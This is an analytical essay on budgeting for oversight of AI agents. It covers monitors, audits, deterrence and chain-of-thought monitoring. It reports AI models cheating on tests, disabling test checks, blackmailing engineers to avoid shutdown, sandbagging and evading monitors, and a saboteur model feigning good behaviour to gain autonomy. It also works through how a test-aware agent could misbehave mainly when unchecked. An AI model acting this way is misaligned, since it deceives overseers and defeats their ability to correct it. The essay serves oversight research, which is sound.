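The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to build agents that do the work of an alignment researcher. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The agents could see one another's scores and build on the best methods. They could not copy answers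 from a stronger model, and the evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

The ten faults were:

- flattery
- giving in to jailbreaks
- obeying instructions hidden in data
- seeking power
- deception
- making unsupported claims
- social bias
- violating privacy
- reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success)
- concealing uncertainty

The best methods reduced all ten. The improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

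For comparison, 28 researchers with experience of these faults each spent up to eight hours on ideas for fixing seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20%.

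The agents tried about 150 methods for each fault and learned from the results, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' best score for each fault was also partly luck, because it was the highest of about 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the results as a direct comparison between the agents and the researchers.

The difference in price is more convincing. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents cost at most $960 over 48 hours, not counting the graphics processors. A researcher paid $150 an hour costs $1,200 for eight hours.

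The repairs had side effects that the check on general abilities was too coarse to catch, since it reliably rejected only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The repaired models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A developer could hardly release a model with that much damage without further work.

Most of the experiments used small models of two to seven billion parameters. In an early test on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours repairing an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The repaired model scored 65% on alignment, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released. Chen and colleagues did not test whether such gains survive extensive further training.

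The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to try for a lucky score. None of these attempts became a reported result, but a company that automates repair also has to monitor the agents doing the repairs.

### Does cheaper repair call for more monitoring?

The budget formula left out the cost of repair. If each detected incident costs c to repair, each detection saves a net rH − c instead of rH, and the best monitoring budget becomes k·ln(λ(rH − c)/k). The table applies this formula to the earlier example, with ten incidents a year at $2m each and k at $1m.

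| Repair | Incidents per year | Harm averted by correction | Best monitoring budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs $500,000 | 10 | 60% | $1.9m |
| Costs $50,000 | 10 | 60% | $2.4m |
| Costs $50,000 and works better | 10 | 90% | $2.9m |
| Costs $50,000 and prevents half of future incidents | 5 | 60% | $1.7m |

When repairs get cheaper, a company should spend more on monitoring because it gains more from each fault it detects. The monitoring budget should fall only if repairs also prevent enough future incidents. Automated repair is likely to have both effects, but on different faults. Chen and colleagues' agents need a benchmark to work against, so they can make known faults rarer but can't reduce unknown ones. A company with such agents should probably spend less on watching for faults it has reliably fixed and more on looking for new kinds, since each discovery gives the agents something to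 repair.

### Repairs that remove only the symptom

Companies often judge a repair by whether their monitor stops flagging the fault. Suppose there are 100 faults a day and the monitor has 80% recall, so it flags 80. After a repair, it flags eight. That could be because only ten faults remain and recall is unchanged, or because all 100 remain and 92 now take a form that the monitor doesn't recognise.

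The mistake can be expensive. If the company believes that incidents have fallen from ten a year to one, the original formula lowers its optimal monitoring budget from $2.5m to about $0.2m. If the faults have only changed form, the company makes this cut just when it needs a better monitor.

A workaround had hidden Anthropic's third bug. In December 2024 its engineers found that their software sometimes dropped the most likely next word, and they added the workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed the deeper bug.

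OpenAI's repair in July 2026, which rebuilt Artifactory, also left the causes in place. No model OpenAI had tried had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the cybersecurity test, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. Training had also rewarded earlier models in the same line for probing the systems around them. OpenAI is now training its models to report broken tasks and to stop safely.

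Retraining can fail in the same way if the new training examples look too much like the fault the company found. In tests with fictional scenarios, models from several companies blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* describes the obvious fix, training on similar scenarios, as risky. A model might learn to behave well in stories about blackmail and remain just as willing to cause harm elsewhere. The risk is greater if the company trains a model against the monitor's flags, because the model may learn to avoid them.

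Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that a developer who keeps patching one issue after another is "sitting on a time bomb". That is too pessimistic about ordinary faults, since a patch that stops password leaks prevents harm even if nobody understands the cause. The warning is more persuasive when the patch removes the evidence that something is wrong.

The best safeguard is to test a repair with a measure that was not used to develop it. Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from their agents and found that methods developed against a single benchmark did not generalise. Tests that a company builds from known faults are still useful for comparing versions. OpenAI found that models that scored better on one such test also tended to behave better in real use, although rates of misbehaviour differed between the test and real use. The company should not cut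 its monitoring budget until a random sample that includes unflagged work confirms that faults have become rarer.

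## Checking as a deterrent

Auditing tax returns finds false ones and also deters people from filing them, while inspecting bolts only finds the bad ones. The budget formula includes only the benefit of finding problems, because it assumes that λ, the number of serious incidents a year, stays the same however much the company spends on monitoring. If checks also deter incidents, λ falls as spending rises, and a check can be worth its cost even when it finds nothing.

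A perfect monitor that reads a random 10% of an agent's work finds 10% of the faults, but it will also prevent nearly all the deliberate ones if the chance of being caught makes misbehaviour not worth the risk to the agent. Whether it does depends on what the agent gains by misbehaving and what it loses if caught.

### Penalties and verification

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974, first published in 1968) treats crime as an economic choice. People commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of the same time and resources. For someone indifferent to risk, deterrence depends only on the probability of conviction times the punishment, so a 10% chance of a $10m fine deters as much as a 50% chance of a $2m fine. Catching offenders is expensive, while a fine costs society almost nothing because someone else receives the money. The cheapest policy would then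 be to catch very few offenders and punish them very severely.

Becker did not think this fitted real offenders. Judges generally believed that a higher chance of conviction deters more than a heavier sentence, which in his model means that offenders like taking risks. In that case the best policy combines a real chance of conviction with a limited punishment. He also noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh. Bankruptcy also limits how heavily a company can be punished.

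Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, asked which claims are worth verifying. In one version of his model, a borrower knows how well a project turned out, but the lender can learn this only through a costly audit. If unaudited reports led to different repayments, the borrower would always choose the one with the lowest repayment. The borrower therefore owes a fixed amount, and the lender audits only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay it. Townsend also showed that auditing such claims at random can leave both sides better off than auditing all of them. He assumed that an audit always reveals the truth.

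The same reasoning suggests checking the claims that an agent would benefit from making falsely. If a coding agent earns credit for passing tests, the company should check a claim that the tests passed before it checks an admission of failure. This priority changes if admissions start to earn credit too, because the agent could report tasks as broken to avoid hard work.

### The inspection game

The inspection game is a simple model from game theory for working out how often to check. Suppose a regulator requires developers to run a safety evaluation. A developer that skips it unnoticed gains g, and one that the regulator catches ends up F worse off than if it had complied. Each check costs the regulator c, and each unnoticed violation does harm L, which is larger than c. The model assumes that a check always finds a violation in time to prevent the harm.

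| | Regulator checks | Regulator does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | Developer 0, regulator −c | Developer 0, regulator 0 |
| Developer skips the evaluation | Developer −F, regulator −c | Developer g, regulator −L |

If developers always complied, the regulator would save money by never checking, and developers would then gain by skipping the evaluation. If developers always skipped it, the regulator would check everyone, and developers would then do better to comply. So in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, the regulator chooses at random whether to check and developers choose at random whether to comply.

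Let a be the audit rate, the probability of a check. Skipping the evaluation brings the developer (1 − a)g − aF on average, and complying brings zero. The two are equal when

a = g/(g + F)

Let v be the violation rate. A check costs c, and not checking costs vL on average. These are equal when

v = c/L

The table gives the audit rate for several payoffs in millions of dollars. The last column gives the audit rate divided by 0.8, on the assumption that a check recognises only 80% of violations.

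| Gain from an unnoticed violation (g) | Loss if caught (F) | Audit rate with perfect checks | Audit rate with 80% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 9 | 31% | 38% |
| 1 | 99 | 1% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | Impossible |

Without a penalty, a developer loses nothing by trying to break the rules, so the regulator has to check every case. If its checks miss one violation in five, even checking every case will not deter violations.

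A heavier penalty does not reduce violations in this equilibrium, because the violation rate, c/L, does not depend on F. It only lets the regulator check less often. The regulator stops adding checks when the violations they find no longer justify their cost, and that point depends on the cost of a check and how much harm it prevents.

Suppose a check costs $200,000, an unnoticed violation does $10m of harm, g is $1m and F is $9m. Then 2% of developers skip the evaluation, and the regulator checks 10% of all developers. On average, the regulator spends $20,000 per developer on checks, and the violations it misses do $180,000 of harm per developer. The total is $200,000 per developer, the same as the cost of checking everyone.

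The regulator can do much better by committing to a checking rate in advance. If it checks 11% of developers regardless of what it finds, a developer that skips the evaluation loses $100,000 on average, so all of them comply. The cost falls to $22,000 per developer. But the checks then find no violations, and anyone who judges the programme by the violations it finds will want to cut it. A company that sets its own audit rate will also be tempted to cut it, so it should fix the rate in a rule or an automated process that is hard to change. Townsend's lender and borrower avoid the problem because they agree when to audit before either knows the outcome.

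The cost-based rule is to keep adding checks until the next one would find too little to justify its cost. This rule gives the wrong answer when an agent changes its behavior in response to being checked. It also has to count the violations the agent doesn't commit because it knows the audit rate.

### A threshold the inspector cannot see

The audit rate needed to deter skipping depends on the agent's payoffs, which the inspector may not know. Suppose the regulator believes that g is $1m and checks 11% of developers, but strong competition has made skipping the evaluation worth $4m. Skipping then brings an average of 0.89 × $4m − 0.11 × $9m, or about $2.6m, so every developer in that position skips the evaluation.

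Checking 11% of bolts when 31% would be better means finding fewer faults. If an agent weighs the gain from a violation against the risk of being caught, the same shortfall can take it from almost never committing violations to always committing them. The change is more gradual if the gain varies between developers or tasks, because each needs a different rate of checking to deter violations.

The regulator would at least notice, since most of its checks would find a violation. It could then raise the audit rate until violations became rare, without learning g or F. This works only if the checks can recognise the violations and the harm in the meantime is tolerable. Adjusting the rate this way also gives an agent that looks ahead a reason to behave well while the regulator is still setting the rate.

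### What a penalty means for a model

A model has no money to lose, but during training the developer can assign a numerical reward to everything it does. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns more reward than the alternatives, so the inequality from the inspection game determines whether training reinforces a violation.

Suppose a model scores 1 point if its code passes the tests, but −1 if a monitor catches it cheating. It can solve 40% of the tasks honestly, so honest work earns 0.4 points on average. Cheating always passes the tests, so if the monitor catches a share p of it, cheating earns 1 − 2p on average. Training favours honest work only if p is above 30%. This matches the formula g/(g + F), where g is the 0.6 points that undetected cheating gains over honest work and F is the 1.4 points that detected cheating loses compared with it.

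If a task is impossible, honest work earns nothing and the threshold rises to 50%. Giving the model 0.4 points for correctly reporting that the task is impossible brings the threshold back to 30%. Rewarding these honest reports lowers the gain from cheating and can be easier than improving the monitor.

A developer is better placed than a regulator here because it sets the rewards and can measure how often honest work succeeds. But it may not know p, the probability of catching cheating, which differs between kinds of cheating. If the monitor catches 90% of blatant cheating but only 5% of disguised cheating, blatant cheating earns −0.8 points on average and disguised cheating earns 0.9. Training then suppresses blatant cheating and strengthens disguised cheating.

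Becker's remedy of a harsher penalty works poorly here. The penalty would have to exceed 11 points to make disguised cheating earn less than honest work. At that level, false alarms from a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would take away more than a quarter of the reward for honest work, and the model might learn to avoid harmless actions that trigger them.

A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed until the next update, so catching it misbehaving does not train it on the spot. A monitor can end the session, and the company can restrict or retrain the model later. People have to infer from the model's behaviour whether the prospect of being caught affects what it does.

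There is some reason to call the effect deterrence. Models can respond to signs that someone is examining them, and OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced alignment test results. Training might also produce a model that pursues reward for its own sake, which could respond to an expected penalty much as Becker's offenders do. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) try to measure this tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* by giving a model contrasting beliefs. If the model's behaviour follows its beliefs about what earns reward, threats and promises can influence it.

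However, a model can learn to comply without expecting to be caught if it doesn't. Højmark and colleagues cite a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Similarly, a model that loses points for cheating may just form a habit of not cheating. A deployed model may also keep no memory between sessions, so it would not remember in later sessions that it had been caught.

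The distinction affects the budget because a model that follows the rules out of habit would keep following them if monitoring were cut, while one deterred by checks would stop once the audit rate fell below the threshold. A company could test for this by telling a model in some tasks that monitors will check half of its work, and in others that nobody will check it. If the model violates the rules more often in the second group, the expectation of being checked affects its behaviour. If there is no difference, the model may have a sound habit, or it may have recognised the test or not believed what it was told.

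"Deterrence" accurately describes a fine's effect on a developer, but it is misleading for training, which changes the model itself as well as what the model expects. Checking might deter a deployed model, but this is a hypothesis, and until a developer has evidence for it, the safer assumption is that F is zero. The inspection game then implies checking everything, and a cheap first layer of detectors can make that affordable.

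Even if a monitor checks every action, an agent may get a harmful one through by trying repeatedly. If the monitor blocks 80% of harmful actions, ten independent attempts give the agent an 89% chance of getting at least one through. If the first block ends the session, the chance is 20%. Ending the session works even on a model indifferent to penalties. Becker made the same point about prison, which reduces crime partly because people cannot commit most offences while inside.

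### Penalising visible intentions

OpenAI has tested the effect of penalizing a model for what it writes while it works. Reasoning models write text, known as a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that they often openly state plans to cheat there, in phrases such as "Let's hack".

The experiment used a model of the same class as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. During training, it received partly written software and had to make all the tests pass. GPT-4o, an older model, monitored it and caught far more cheating when it could read the chain of thought as well as the actions than when it saw only the actions. Twice during training, the model found a way to cheat that worked on nearly every task, and OpenAI's staff had to fix the flaws that allowed it.

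OpenAI then trained a version of the model that received a lower reward whenever its chain of thought triggered the monitor. This version solved more tasks honestly and cheated less than one trained without the penalty. But it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of this cheating.

In one example, the model without the penalty wrote that it would make the software skip every test, and then did so. The penalised model's reasoning covered several plausible causes of a bug, and the model then replaced a test's line for checking the result with one that did nothing.

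The inequality predicts this result. The penalty applied to writing down an intention to cheat, so a model could avoid it by cheating without writing that down. For that kind of cheating, p was close to zero, so even a much larger penalty would have had little effect.

The monitor in this part of the experiment read only the chain of thought, because OpenAI wanted to study its effect in isolation. A monitor that also read the actions might have noticed the disabled test. So the experiment is good evidence that penalising a model's reasoning makes it less informative, but it does not show how much cheating a monitor with full access would miss.

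OpenAI recommended that developers avoid putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought, so that it can be used for monitoring. If the raw text is unfit to show users, a separate model can summarise it. If a developer penalises a model in training for what the monitor flags, the model's work becomes somewhat more honest, but the monitor catches a smaller share of the misbehaviour, and the developer may not notice.

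Developers have also applied such pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI made a similar mistake with some of its models, investigated, and concluded that substantial effects were unlikely. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI's evidence removes 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

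### How readable models' reasoning remains

For more than a year after the experiment, findings were mostly encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) used 13 evaluations to measure how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from the information it is given. In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought was much more effective than reading only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor, and two large training runs did not materially reduce monitorability.

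The study also found that a small model that reasons for longer can do nearly as well as a large one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but uses more computing power. OpenAI calls this sacrifice a "monitorability tax". The usual figure for monitoring overhead would omit it, because the model uses the extra computing power, not the monitor. If the smaller model needed 30% more computing power for the same work, the developer would have to supply it even before running a monitor.

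A cheaper option is to ask the model follow-up questions about what it did and have the monitor read the reasoning behind its replies. This helped in OpenAI's preliminary tests, and a developer can limit it to suspicious cases.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested whether models could disguise their reasoning if told to. Researchers gave 13 models problems with an added instruction about the chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lower case. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, and slightly more often when told that someone was monitoring them. Following a style instruction is only a proxy for hiding a bad intention, but OpenAI proposed tracking how often models can do it as an early warning.

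Readability is hard to measure even when a model isn't disguising its reasoning. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined an apparent drop in readability late in one training run. The drop appeared in a test of whether monitors can spot a model deliberately underperforming. They found that the model had mostly stopped underperforming, so the test was scoring the monitor on random errors. A better filter left too few valid cases to report, so although the drop was not real, the test could no longer show that readability had held up.

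In September 2026, OpenAI warned of a "substantial decrease" in monitorability with GPT-6 Astra, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Astra scored 60.9% for controlling its reasoning, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, Astra could underperform on tests undetected and sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting the company's internal monitors.

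OpenAI also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. The flags alone can no longer show whether misbehaviour or the monitor's recall has halved. Other alignment tests support OpenAI's view that Astra behaves better, and most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which the model was asked to evade monitoring.

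Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that can do more of its reasoning internally, outside the text that a monitor reads. Some safety researchers worry less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning. They were not necessarily saying that the design had made Astra harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. A standard would matter because a developer that avoids the technique on its own may lose ground to those that use it.

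### When both sides want the same thing

In the inspection game, the agent gains from what the inspector wants to prevent. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies the opposite case, in which a model and its human overseer share a reward and only need to coordinate.

At each step, the model either acts alone or asks for oversight, and the human simultaneously decides whether to trust it or oversee it. The human can replace the action or shut the model down only if the model asks and the human oversees. The shared reward includes a large penalty for an unsafe action, and a small penalty each time the model asks and each time the human oversees.

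Overman and Bayati prove that if any pair of strategies is completely safe, the safe pair with the lowest expected oversight cost is stable, meaning that neither side can lower the cost by changing only its own strategy while keeping everything safe. Safe pairs never incur the large penalty, so their shared reward is the negative of the oversight cost. A safe change could therefore raise the reward only by lowering the cost, which is already the lowest of any safe pair.

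In one simulation, asking and overseeing each carry a penalty of 0.1, and an unsafe action carries a penalty of 50. In a single step, the combined penalty of 0.2 is worth accepting if oversight lowers the chance of an unsafe action by more than 0.4 percentage points.

The result does not guarantee that the two sides will reach the safe arrangement with the smallest losses, because the full game also has an equilibrium in which the model never asks and the human never oversees. If the human never oversees, the model loses 0.1 by asking, and if the model never asks, the human loses 0.1 by overseeing. This is true however large the penalty for an unsafe action.

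In practice, training led to the better arrangement. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, violations fell from about 15% to zero, and each side intervened in 28% of steps instead of about half. A second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant handled tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. At risky steps in the test scenarios, the model asked 99.4% of the time and the overseer responded 99.8% of the time. At safe steps, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%. A language model played the human in these scenarios, so the figures are weak evidence of how a tired or busy person would respond.

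The result depends mostly on the assumption of a shared reward. Overman and Bayati also consider rewards that differ between the human and the model by a private amount of up to κ in either direction. When the model benefits from switching from asking to acting alone, the switch can then leave the human worse off by up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each step's reward relative to the step before. With γ at 0.99 and κ at 0.1, that is 40 points, nearly as much as the penalty for an unsafe action.

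A developer can give both sides the same reward in training but can't be sure the deployed model pursues it. Overman and Bayati designed the game for cooperative agents, with which the danger is that people trust a model too much or can't keep up with it. An agent with hidden objectives might never ask, and the game's rules would then prevent anyone from intervening.

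## When the agent's objectives are hidden

The fourth premise of the cost-based argument is that the company knows what its agent is trying to achieve. An agent with its own aims might work honestly where it expects a check and pursue those aims elsewhere. The company could then learn little about the unchecked work from a clean record.

### Adverse selection and pooling

Adverse selection occurs when one side of a deal knows something important beforehand that the other side can't find out. In the usual example, the seller of a used car knows whether it is sound, but the buyer doesn't and so offers the price of an average car. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so the average quality of the cars still on offer falls.

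*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the idea to AI. A model that conceals its aims until after deployment is a case of adverse selection, and one that conceals its actions while in use is a case of what economists call moral hazard.

A developer makes its models instead of buying them, but it still selects among them. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 candidate versions of a model, ten have a hidden objective. The 990 faithful versions pass a release test 60% of the time, because they admit when they can't do a task. The ten with a hidden objective do whatever it takes to pass, and they pass 95% of the time. Selecting the versions that pass therefore makes things slightly worse, raising the share with a hidden objective from 1% to 1.6%.

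Perhaps more often, both kinds of model would pass equally well. Game theorists call it pooling when agents with different aims act alike, so that their actions don't reveal which is which. Pooling makes sense for an agent with other aims if behaving well now sets those aims back only a little and leads to wider permissions or less supervision later.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reasoned this way. The researchers had trained versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic. In a test scenario, a supposed employee ordered one of these models to release another AI model without authorisation. In its reasoning, the saboteur mentioned its hidden goal, considered that the order might be a test, and noted that refusing could build trust and give it more autonomy for real sabotage later. It refused, as a faithful model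 would have. Because the researchers had trained the goal into the model, the example shows that a current model can think like this, but not that ordinary models do.

### What a passed test proves

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a passed test on the probability of a hidden objective. Let p be the probability before the test, h the chance that an agent with a hidden objective passes, and f the chance that a faithful agent passes. After a pass, the probability is

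ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

The table starts from a probability of 1% and assumes that a faithful agent passes 95% of the time.

| Chance that an agent with a hidden objective passes | Probability of a hidden objective after a pass |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.00% |
| 90% | 0.95% |
| 50% | 0.53% |
| 20% | 0.21% |
| 5% | 0.05% |

If agents with and without hidden objectives pass a test equally often, the company learns nothing from a pass, however difficult the test was. To lower the probability of a hidden objective from 1% to 0.2%, the company needs a test that an agent with one would fail about four times in five.

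Many weak tests can add up to a strong one, but only if their results are independent. If agents with hidden objectives pass each test 90% of the time and faithful agents pass 95% of the time, it takes 21 passes in a row to lower the probability of hidden objectives from 1% to below 0.33%. But an agent that recognises one test will probably recognise others like it. Suppose that half of all agents with hidden objectives can spot every test the company has, and that the other half fail sooner or later. If faithful agents always pass, no number of passes can bring the probability much below 0.5%, because the agents that spot every test remain. To get down to 0.2%, the company would need to know that no more than a fifth of agents with hidden objectives can spot every test, and it can't learn that from the tests they pass.

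### A budget that depends on a fraction of a percent

Suppose the coding company's model has a hidden objective with probability p, and that the objective would cause $5bn of harm within the year. The objective is hard to detect, so k, the measure of how expensive detection is, is $10m. As before, correction prevents 60% of the harm if the company detects the problem in time. Preventable harm is p × $5bn × 0.6, or p × $3bn, and the budget formula becomes

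m* = $10m × ln(300p)

The best budget is zero until 300p exceeds 1, which happens at a probability of about 0.33%.

| Probability of the hidden objective | Expected harm without monitoring | Best budget for detecting it | Chance of detecting it in time, if it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $10m | $0 | 0% |
| 0.33% | $17m | $0 | 0% |
| 0.5% | $25m | $4.1m | 33% |
| 1% | $50m | $11.0m | 67% |
| 5% | $250m | $27.1m | 93% |

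Two engineers could honestly guess the chance of a hidden objective at 0.2% and 1% and hardly notice that they disagreed, yet the first would spend nothing on looking for one and the second would spend $11m a year.

A company that can't choose between the two figures can average them. Equal weights give 0.6% and a budget of $5.9m. Averaging is sound as decision theory, but the weights are guesses too, and anyone who wants a budget of zero can get it by putting more than five-sixths of the weight on 0.2%.

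The formula also assumes that enough spending will detect almost anything. If the agent can recognise the company's checks, some hidden objectives will go undetected however much the company spends. If even unlimited spending would expose only a third of them, preventable harm falls by two-thirds, and the best budget is zero even at a probability of 1%. The recommended budget therefore shrinks as the agent gets better at deceiving its monitors. This is correct for detection, which prevents little harm from such an agent, but it does not mean that the danger is small.

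### Can any evidence tell 0.2% from 1%?

A company can't use past models to show that hidden objectives are very rare. By the rule of three, it would need about 1,500 comparable models, all known to be free of hidden objectives, to put the rate below 0.2% with 95% confidence. Developers have released far fewer frontier models than that. They would also need to know that each one had no hidden objectives, which is what they are trying to find out.

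A more promising approach is to put a hidden objective into a model and see whether auditors can find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) introduced this method. Four human research teams investigated a model trained to keep a goal secret, and the paper reports that three of them found the goal.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that can play it repeatedly. Under realistic conditions, a single agent found the hidden goal 13% of the time. It often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had developed the agent on the same game, so it might do worse on a new one.

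*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced a broader set of 56 target models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattery, secret political loyalties or opposition to AI regulation, and each trained not to confess. An investigating agent could chat with a target and then submit ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue.

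The table shows how much a clean result from each of these audits would lower a 1% probability that a model has a hidden objective. The calculation assumes that each audit detects naturally occurring objectives as often as implanted ones and has no false positives.

| Audit | Share of hidden behaviours found | Probability of a hidden objective after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one agent | 13% | 0.87% |
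| AuditBench, chat alone | 35.5% | 0.65% |
| Anthropic, many agents combined | 42% | 0.58% |
| AuditBench, best tool | 58% | 0.42% |

All four results are above the 0.33% threshold, so a company that started at 1% would still want to spend something on detection. Real audits do make false accusations, and allowing for them would raise the figures in the last column. They could be a serious problem with AuditBench's scoring, because an auditor that offers ten guesses about a model with nothing to hide will be wrong ten times. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might find more.

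A second clean audit with the best tool would bring the probability down to 0.18% if the two audits were independent, but they probably wouldn't be. The tool succeeded about 85% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, which implies only about 31% on models that had learned it from example conversations. If a model with a natural hidden objective resembled the second group, one clean audit would leave the probability at 0.69%, and a second might miss the objective for the same reason as the first.

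Treutlein and colleagues had the best result. They gave a human auditor three saboteurs and two harmless models, without saying which was which. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per model, and the auditor sorted all five models correctly within two hours. The human was essential because the agent's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Averaging over thousands of other conversations hid the incriminating ones. The auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the most suspicious conversations.

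This is good evidence that Anthropic's audit can catch a model that sabotages openly. But the saboteurs weren't trained to hide their behaviour or notice tests, and catching all three is statistically consistent with an audit that misses up to 63% of saboteurs. At that miss rate, a clean audit would lower the probability that a model is a saboteur only from 1% to 0.63%.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which looked for models that deliberately underperform, acknowledges the same limit. It used ten models and one team of auditors, who couldn't repeat the game because they would already know the answers, so it could show how audits fail but not estimate a detection rate.

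Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on its automated audit. This is a reason to expect less of the misbehaviour that the audit can provoke and recognise, but it can't settle whether the chance of a hidden objective is 0.2% or 1%. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a further doubt about an earlier Anthropic assessment. The grading models came largely from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

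### Models that notice tests

An agent can limit its good behaviour to tests only if it can distinguish them from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured this ability in 12 models. It gave each model 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

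The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. Scores rose from 0.78 to 0.83 for the OpenAI models and from 0.76 to 0.89 for the Anthropic models. Size may explain part of the Anthropic increase, because that comparison starts with a small model, Haiku, and ends with a large one, Opus.

It is difficult to measure how well a model can recognise a test. A fixed set of questions drew out much less of this ability from some models than from others, so Li and colleagues chose questions for each model separately. They also found that about 11% of the variation in the ratings of real-use records was due to which model had produced them. Every model that judged Claude's work rated it as more like real use than other models' work. Because the researchers asked the models outright whether they were seeing a test, they measured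 whether a model can recognise one, which may differ from whether it thinks about being tested while working.

A score of 0.8 at recognising tests would be enough for an agent to mislead a company badly. Suppose that 10% of a coding agent's tasks are tests mixed in with real work, and that the agent misbehaves whenever it thinks the chance of a test is below 10%, a threshold like those in the inspection game. It notices signs of testing in 80% of the tests and mistakenly in 20% of the real tasks, which corresponds to a score of 0.8. The chance of a test is 31% when it notices signs, so it behaves, and 2.7% when it notices none, so it misbehaves. The company therefore finds misbehaviour in 20% of its tests, while the rate in real work is 80%.

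To deter this agent, the company would have to make 31% of all tasks tests. If the agent recognized 95% of the tests and mistook only 5% of the real tasks for tests, that share would be 68%.

Developers also count how often models remark that they might be in a test. Li and colleagues report that the rate rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic found the rate significantly higher in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. Such remarks were less common in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which tested six openly available models on prompts from the MASK benchmark. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and no more than 0.2% contained an explicit statement of it.

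A model can suspect that it is being tested without writing so, which makes a low count of such remarks weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity suggested unspoken suspicion in about 29% of the transcripts from the main behavioural tests.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes behaviour, and the evidence points to a modest effect. Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and repeated its audit. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the company as reporting modest increases in some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, and limited effects on other measures. The model may therefore behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. Alternatively, considering whether a request is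 a test may be part of how the model detects suspicious ones, in which case it would be equally careful outside tests. The suppression reduced the model's remarks about testing more than its unspoken awareness, so the experiment may have understated the effect.

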